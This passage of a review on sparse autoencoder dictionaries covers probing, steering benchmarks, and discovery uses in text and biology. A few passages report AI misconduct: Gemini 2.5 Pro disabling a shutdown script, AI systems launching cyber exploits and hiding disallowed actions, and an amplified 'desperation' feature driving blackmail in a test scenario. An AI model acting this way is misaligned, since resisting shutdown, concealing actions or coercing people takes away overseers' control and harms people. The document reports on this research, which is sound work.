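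Park and colleagues' method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to multi-token names such as Babe Ruth by learning a linear map from a category member's activation in one layer to the category's activation in a later layer.

### The shape each dictionary expects

Different dictionary designs suit different shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumptions about shape built into each design from the region of activation space in which each feature can fire.

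With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, no single flat boundary separates the middle one from the other two. TopK keeps only the K largest feature activations, so the regions where its features fire are more flexible and mostly depend on angle. But because K is fixed, TopK suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

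The researchers tested this on artificial clusters of points. For a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of at most 0.5 out of 1. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

They also designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each feature has a landmark in activation space and fires when the activation is close to it. The feature strengths always sum to one, but the number of active features can vary. SpaDE isolated the difficult cluster perfectly. It also produced the most specialised features on a vision model and on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split concepts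 too finely. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim it is the best design for every purpose.

### Looking for groups instead of single features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well dictionaries represent curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would cover the curve's whole subspace, and their strengths would change smoothly along the curve. For the weekday circle, three features pointing 120 degrees apart would be enough. Alternatively, each feature could cover one stretch of the curve, as in Haiku.

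The five designs tested mostly fell in between, using many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some fired on a particular final digit, while others tracked the decade. Together the features contained all the information, but no small group of them contained the whole curve.

To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues look at which features fire together. They set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit a model in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

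exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, so Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. Jᵢⱼ is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Thursday might. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same structure.

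In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, while similarity of direction did not. Engels and colleagues, however, found the weekday circle by grouping similar directions. Features at distant points on a curve can have very different directions, so a similarity search may work for some curves and miss others. The new method, applied to a whole dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one that nobody had specified, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still consider it a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

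A more direct solution is to learn subspaces from the start. Engels and colleagues' version of the hypothesis suggests the form

ĥ = V₁**f**₁ + V₂**f**₂ + … ,

where each Vᵢ is a small set of directions and **f**ᵢ is a short list of coordinates, zero for most inputs. A weekday element would have two directions, and its coordinates would give both the day and its distance from the others. Single features can supply that only once someone has found the whole group. Lamsiyah and colleagues include subspace and manifold methods in their survey, but say their value depends on whether the groups capture the distinction a researcher is studying.

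Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why steering with single features is unreliable, since changing one tile can push an activation off the curve. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured a similar unreliability in Gemma 2 2B by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the changes in the model's output scores. The changes rarely lined up along one direction. For features linked to a city's country, they more often stayed within a few directions, while for features involved in copying text they were mostly scattered. The scatter for copying features has a simpler explanation than curvature, because the right output depends on the text being copied.

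### A curve or a cluster?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the positions between days on the weekday ring have meaning. The ring alone doesn't show this, because a smooth curve can pass through any seven points. In Mistral, though, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on several models. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

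| Test | Expected on a continuous ring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer around the ring at a constant speed in an early layer | The output changes steadily | It changes in seven steps, with little change near each day |
| Mention different times of day | Activations spread out between the days | They shift by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart |
| Steer halfway to the next day | The model predicts a different hour | The prediction moves by less than 0.02 hours |
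| Collect weekdays from web text | Activations fill the gaps | They form seven clusters, after correction for shifts that affect all days equally |

Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved activations around the ring about as far as times of day did. The model represents the hour along a separate direction, and steering equally far along that direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring rather than into the gap between the days.

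Steering around the ring near the end of the model changes the output smoothly, but this is weak evidence of a continuous concept, because activations there probably translate almost directly into scores for the words "Monday" and "Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model arranged cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use the circle for the computation.

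Their results favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays may suit that view unusually well, because there are only seven. The line-length study gives better evidence for a curve. In that study, ordinary text supplies every count between the peaks of two neighbouring features, and replacing one count with another changes where Haiku breaks the line.

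## Do dictionaries do practical jobs better than simpler tools?

A dictionary could divide a model's concepts in the wrong places and still be useful. Usefulness is also easier to test than correctness, because researchers can compare a dictionary with other methods on the same job. They have mostly compared methods on detecting a known concept in a model's activations and on steering the model towards one.

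### Detecting a known concept

When training data is scarce or messy, an ordinary probe can easily fit accidental patterns, because it has thousands of weights to adjust. A probe that uses only a few features, each standing for something recognisable, should fit fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or a tweet is happy. They took the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from Gemma 2 9B, and trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on it, from logistic regression (the linear probe described earlier) to small neural networks. For the dictionary probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a logistic regression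 on those alone.

With so many methods and tasks, some dictionary probe will score best on some task by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by picking the one that did best on validation data, and then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the dictionary probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

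They then tested the difficult conditions in which dictionaries were supposed to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. The dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

Eight tasks measured how well probes handled unfamiliar data, using test texts that differed from the training texts. In one task, a probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences was tested on sentences in another language. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally performed better than the dictionary probe.

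The dictionary did help the researchers investigate this failure. Because its features were readable, the spurious ones were easy to remove, but removing them didn't help much. The researchers had a language model rank the eight features in the "living room" probe by relevance, and it put a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for materials in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. The same treatment raised the score by 0.052 on another task, while a third task seemed to need all eight features.

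Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to a real safeguard. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, and then tested the probes on jailbreaks left out of training. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, which left little room for improvement, but the dictionary probes did worse. The team cited this and parallel work as its reason for giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

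### Personal data in live traffic

The company Goodfire found the opposite. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire is describing its own product, but it includes a comparison in which the product did not perform best.

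Goodfire trained classifiers to detect personal data in messages. To avoid training on customers' personal data, it used messages written by a language model, then tested the classifiers on real messages in English and Japanese. The classifiers used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one. Classifiers given dictionary features found more of the personal data in real messages than those given raw activations, and they lost less accuracy between synthetic and real text.

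Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to do the task directly. It matched the dictionary probes at finding each item's exact boundaries and beat them at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire argues that the dictionary is more flexible, because a company that already runs Llama and the dictionary can add a detector for another kind of data at little cost, without disturbing the existing ones.

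When Goodfire prompted Llama to find the personal data and write out the answer, its F1 score was 51%. The dictionary probe, which used the same model's activations, scored 96%. The activations were clearly more useful than the output here, but this result is stronger evidence for probes in general than for dictionaries.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. Its shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its probes labelled single tokens instead of whole prompts, and its dictionary was smaller relative to the model. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama doesn't officially support. In a separate test on the synthetic data, the dictionary probes had no advantage when all the text was in English.

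The type of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire's best classifiers used decision trees, which split on one number at a time. That suits dictionary features, which have individual meanings, better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many entries. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which weighs all the numbers together, but it did worse than the trees.

### Steering against a prompt

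Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that a feature can change what a model writes, but so can a sentence in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen detection and steering methods on two Gemma 2 models.

The tests used 500 concepts per layer, for two layers in each of two models. The concepts came from the labels of public dictionary features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The methods that learn from labelled data received 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. Generating each set of examples with a language model cost less than a cent.

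In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

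| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
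| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer with one point on each count. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five out of six answers steered with a dictionary feature got zero points on at least one count.

Much of the failure at detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the labels to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They note that the automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader concepts. However, the test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

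Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but steered worse than the dictionary. A probe's direction only has to separate texts with the concept from texts without it, so adding that direction to an activation may not produce the concept.

### What changed in the reply

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better steering from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B under the same scoring rule. On several topics, the average scores came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

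Jørgensen and Hansen began with concepts that people had already labelled. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, the researchers looked for a feature that fired often in posts with the tag and seldom in other posts. They discarded tags with too few posts, removed features that were likely to steer badly according to an existing measure, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs of tags and features.

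They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept. The strength is probably not the main reason the results differ. When Jørgensen and Hansen reproduced the test with 100 random features and their public labels, the scores were largely consistent with those in AxBench. Using less sparse dictionaries also made little difference.

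The choice of features seems to matter more. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, even when both sets kept their public labels. This held even without the measure that predicts steering, so matching features to tags had already picked out many that influence the output.

AxBench measures how well a typical feature steers towards the concept in its label, while the reply shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well. The reply also used easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on its Stack Exchange tags than on the AxBench labels. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too, but its score comes from the AxBench labels, so "close to LoRA" is not a like-for-like result.

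Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking whether a feature's label is right.

### Why a readable feature may not steer

A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it. The effect of steering depends on how later layers use the feature's direction, which those texts don't show.

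Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example from Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two similar features active on the same token. Both usually fire on code that mentions green, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it as "Green".

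The feature that changed the answer connects to later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other feature connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates using different information. If the right feature comes in place r out of n, its normalised rank is

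(r − 1) / (n − 1),

which is 0 for first place and averages 0.5 for guesses.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Claude did little better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the right feature's average rank from 0.446 to 0.355, which in a group of five would move it from place 2.8 to 2.4. The groups were hard by design, and there were only ten of them, so Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

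The same problem affects audits. Goel and colleagues examined several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a blackmail scenario like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used. Only one made the model commit blackmail when amplified. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. An auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have monitored the wrong one.

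In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features that directly promote a clear set of words. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens were closely related, as "frozen" and "freezer" are. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though this share depends on the thresholds they chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the earliest layers and more than half did in the last.

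They tested this by ablating pairs of features of similar strength, one that passed and one that failed. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the feature that passed had a larger effect on the score of its top token. Many early features seem to recognise words in the input instead, and some features may work by changing which tokens the model attends to. Amplifying one of these features does not necessarily bring its topic into the answer. A feature's effect can also change with the context, as it did in Hoang and colleagues' ablations.

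Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared readability with steering across 90 dictionaries, which covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by how well features' labels predicted which texts activate them, and steering with the AxBench score. They then compared every pair of dictionaries. Ignoring ties, the statistic they used is

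τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs,

where a pair agrees if the more readable dictionary also steers better. The result was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed, when unrelated scores would give 50%. The link was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and there was no clear link in the least sparse ones.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores were 52.52% higher on average than with the best earlier selection method, but τ fell to about zero. This may be because more readable dictionaries have fewer features that do nothing, and selecting by effect removes those anyway. The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the more readable of two features in one dictionary will steer better, which would have to be tested by steering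 with both.

### Known and unknown targets

Perhaps these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong jobs. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries are good for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly recommend building a data set whenever there is a clear thing to study.

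Someone who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a simpler method, such as a probe, on exactly that distinction. A dictionary learns to reproduce activations in general, so its closest feature may be too narrow or too broad, or it may have no feature for the concept. But training a probe requires examples of the concept, so it only works for concepts people can already name.

Most of the evidence suggests that dictionaries don't beat simpler tools when the concept is already known. In AxBench, examples costing less than a cent were enough to beat the dictionary at detecting concepts. The DeepMind team also cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which targeted the model's awareness of being tested. Dictionary features did no better there than directions made from pairs of prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen did find features that steer towards known topics, but they needed labelled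 posts to choose them, so they lost the dictionary's main advantage of not needing labels.

Goodfire's detector is the main exception, because the dictionary beat ordinary probes even though personal data is a known concept. However, the training examples were unlike the real messages. The availability of good examples may matter more than whether a concept is known.

Discovery tasks also need comparisons with simpler methods, but have had fewer of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionary features to find misleading patterns and labelling errors in data sets, but simple baselines then found the same problems. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline.

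The DeepMind team lists finding a model's hidden goal among the successes of dictionaries. In that exercise, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a secret goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, also worked well.

The study of line breaks in Haiku supports the argument more strongly, because the dictionary worked there after probes and patching had made little progress. It also shows that the two kinds of tool can work together, since simple averages of activations became useful once the dictionary had shown what to look for.

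### Two laboratories change their priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also announced that DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team gives its work on sparse autoencoders as one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mostly by how accurately a dictionary reproduced activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. The team learned far more from tasks such as probing on unfamiliar data. It also thinks that near-complete reverse engineering is still far off, while partial understanding has already helped with safety.

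One of its examples needed no access to activations. While working through mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

The post is only mildly critical of dictionaries. It calls them a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and says the team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The team is still interested in dictionary research that could reveal whether a model is scheming.

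One reader objected in the comments that major scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned them around an application. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. Benchmarks such as AxBench can't settle that disagreement, since they measure what current methods can do, not what basic research might lead to.

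A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described its own change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

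Lindsey concludes that methods for monitoring activations directly have become more urgent. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

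These reasons concern which problems need attention soon, not how well dictionaries work. Dictionaries may still play a part in the new work, since Anthropic was already using their features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

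## Can the extracted structure teach people something new?

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) recommends dictionaries for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Such a discovery could be about the model, a collection of texts or the world, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Subject | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line | Changing the activations changes the output as predicted |
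| A collection of texts | Headlines that mention surprise get more clicks | The pattern holds in texts that played no part in finding it |
| The world | A certain compound turns heat into electricity | A measurement of the compound |

Even if a discovery made with a feature dictionary is confirmed, someone might have been able to make it by asking a chatbot or counting words. Chatbots are least reliable when asked about themselves. Haiku, for example, incorrectly described how it adds numbers. But a chatbot can read headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common, so a dictionary has to improve on those suggestions.

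### Thermoelectrics and chess

Two older projects tried to learn from a model's internal structure without using a feature dictionary. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained word vectors on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts, treating chemical formulas as words. They ranked materials by how close each formula's vector was to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A formula can rank highly without appearing near that word if it appears near terms, such as "band gap", that often accompany known thermoelectrics.

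To test the rankings, the researchers trained a separate set of vectors for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only the abstracts available by then. From each set, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. CuGaTe₂, one of the best thermoelectrics now known, would have ranked in the top five in 2008, four years before its publication in 2012.

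The advantage fell to about three times when the comparison was with materials that have a band gap, so part of the success came from recognising semiconductors. A material can also be studied without working well, and scientists reading the same literature may have followed the same hints. In a sense, ordinary statistics did find these materials, since word vectors are a compressed record of which words appear near each other.

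Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻, and looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for many such pairs, with as few non-zero entries in v as possible. They kept a vector only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrate it, and if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

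Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen with these vectors, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, though by very different amounts. With so few players and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they learned the concepts or just got used to this type of puzzle.

This procedure would also work on a language model, where researchers could find a direction by contrast, filter out what people already know and test whether people can learn the rest. There is less reason to expect something new, though, because a language model learns mostly from what people have written, whereas AlphaZero trained without human games. A language model may be most likely to produce something new by connecting facts that no single person has put together, as happened with the thermoelectrics. AlphaZero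 also can't produce language, so nobody could have learned these concepts by asking it.

### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a dictionary to learn about a collection of texts. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. It works as follows:

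1. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a TopK autoencoder on these embeddings. Around a thousand features are enough, because the dictionary only has to describe one kind of text.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the feature strengths, with an L1 penalty on its weights that sets most of them to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features are left.
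3. For each of these features, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates 200 further texts.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads texts held out from the earlier steps and records whether each description applies. A second regression then tests whether each description predicts the outcome when the other 19 are taken into account.

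With 20 hypotheses, chance alone would often make one look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The last step doesn't use the dictionary, so many of the faults that make features unreliable as monitors matter less here. A feature can have gaps caused by absorption, or fail to reappear when the dictionary is trained with another seed, and still suggest a hypothesis that turns out to be true.

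A short theorem explains when a good feature leads to a good description. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ is one minus the description's precision or recall, whichever is lower, divided by a number that is close to 1 for rare properties. Suppose a feature separates the outcomes by 0.16 and fires on 5% of texts, and its description applies to 5% of them. If precision and recall are both 95%, δ is about 0.05, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.11. If they are both 80%, δ is 0.21 and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is why the descriptions need their own test.

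The researchers tried the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp and speeches in the US Congress. They compared it with three alternatives. BERTopic groups texts by their embeddings and labels the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe that network's neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant.

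| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The advantage was large for headlines and small for reviews. For reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses taken together predicted the ratings slightly better, but some of them nearly restated the rating, such as one about disappointment with the overall dining experience. HypotheSAEs produced more specific hypotheses, including mentions of food poisoning and rude staff.

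Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks, while those with questions to the reader or stories about helping a community tended to get fewer. Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article, so differences between articles or readers can't explain these results. But surprise itself may not cause the extra clicks, because headlines that mention it may differ from their alternatives in other ways.

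### Counting words or asking a chatbot

For the speeches, the method can be compared with ordinary statistics. An earlier study had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Given a random speech from each party, a regression using only counts of these phrases matched the speeches to the right parties 61% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Movva and colleagues ran their method again to get 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those raised the figure to 74%, and 28 of them still improved the prediction after controlling for the phrases.

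The hypotheses were also easier to understand. The phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, but it doesn't show whether the speaker supports or opposes the companies. The matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them. But a fixed list of phrases is not the best method based on word counts. A classifier that used every word might have narrowed the gap, although its weights would have been harder to interpret.

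The comparison with asking a model directly is weaker evidence. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write its descriptions. Both models date from 2024. Movva and colleagues argue that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time, but this is much less true of the models of late 2026. They also compared their results on headlines with five human-checked hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model. All 15 of their own hypotheses remained significant alongside those five. The dictionary found patterns that language models of the time had missed, but someone would have to repeat the test to know whether current models still miss them.

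The dictionary's cost advantage is more lasting because HypoGeniC and NLParam need a language model to judge every training text, so their cost grows with the collection. Once a dictionary is trained, computing its features takes very little compute, and the method needs a language model only for the descriptions and the final test. Movva and colleagues estimate that either of the other methods would cost more than $500 on 200,000 reviews, compared with about $1 for theirs.

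Later work addresses the statistical risks of this approach. A researcher who tests 10,000 features at the 5% level should expect about 500 false alarms even if none of the features matters. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings the method to economics, therefore uses tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other variables when selecting features, because a pattern can reverse between groups. A theme might be typical of Republicans in speeches on one subject and of Democrats in speeches on another, and the two patterns would cancel out in the full collection.

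The texts can also be language model outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to find differences between chatbots' replies. Grok-4, for example, asked users for additional context more often than GPT-5 did. The paper also lists differences in punctuation and corrupted characters, which are real but not very interesting.

Without a comparison of this kind, the most prominent features may reveal little about a particular collection. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) ranks features mainly by how often and how strongly they fire, to choose good training examples for a language model. The same four features ranked highest in two different sets of instructions and replies. Those features may be useful for choosing examples, but they don't show how the two collections differ.

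### A map and a vocabulary

A map can help people explore a feature dictionary that is too long to read and hard to search without knowing what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on the 16 passages that activated it most strongly. An embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a layout algorithm placed similar ones close together at several levels of detail. Users start with broad regions and zoom in. Within the punctuation region, the researchers found a rare feature for dashes and list markers.

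The map arranges features by their descriptions rather than their directions, so two features that the model uses quite differently will be neighbours if GPT-5 mini described them similarly. Any mistakes in the descriptions affect the map too. The map can help someone decide what to investigate, but distances on it aren't evidence about how the model organises its concepts. The researchers illustrate the tool with examples and don't test whether it helps people find things faster.

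*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger evidence for a discovery about models. It studies retrieval models, which search a collection by turning the query and each document into vectors and comparing them. The researchers trained a TopK dictionary of 32,768 features on the models' activations for ordinary web text, with 16 features active per token. They then treated the features as words and searched with BM25, a standard formula from before the era of neural networks.

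BM25 gives more weight to rare words. If n of a collection's N documents contain a word, its weight is

ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

In a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in 400,000 gets about 0.4. Each repetition of a word within a document adds less than the one before. With a typical setting and a document of average length, ten occurrences count about twice as much as one.

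The formula works well for languages because they have a few very common words and many rare ones. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Clavié and colleagues found that the features roughly follow the same law, although the dictionary was not trained to produce this pattern. Some features stood for particular words and others for narrow or broad meanings.

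Searching with these features worked at least as well as comparing vectors in the usual way for both single-vector models tested. The gain was especially large on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of representing a document as one vector. On LIMIT, the best single-vector models find fewer than 10% of the right documents, while BM25, which matches the actual words, finds over 95%.

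So the models held information that their normal output didn't use, much as Gekhman and colleagues found for facts. The dictionary may not explain the whole result, because it is applied to the activations of every token, while the usual comparison uses only one vector per document. But the extracted vocabulary finds the right documents, which is a practical test that a map of descriptions doesn't pass.

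Peng and colleagues also compare features to words. They note that human languages developed separately, yet nearly all have words for things like "river", "knee" and "five". In their theory, different feature dictionaries arrive at the same features because of a similar pressure to give short descriptions of many situations. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't test the theory.

### Proteins and genomes

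Biology may offer the best chance of learning something new about the world. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and genome language models train on DNA. Their training data comes from nature rather than human writing, which makes them more like AlphaZero than like a chatbot. They can't answer questions in words, so researchers have to look inside them to find out what they have learned.

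Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, describe the aim as studying the model to study the biology. So far, most results have instead come from using known biology to check the features. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found up to 2,548 features per layer in the protein model ESM-2 that matched known concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules. Rediscovering known concepts shows that the features are meaningful, which is necessary before anyone can trust an unfamiliar one. In August 2025, MIT News quoted Onkar Gujral, who worked on a similar study, as expecting to learn new biology from models once they "get a lot more powerful".

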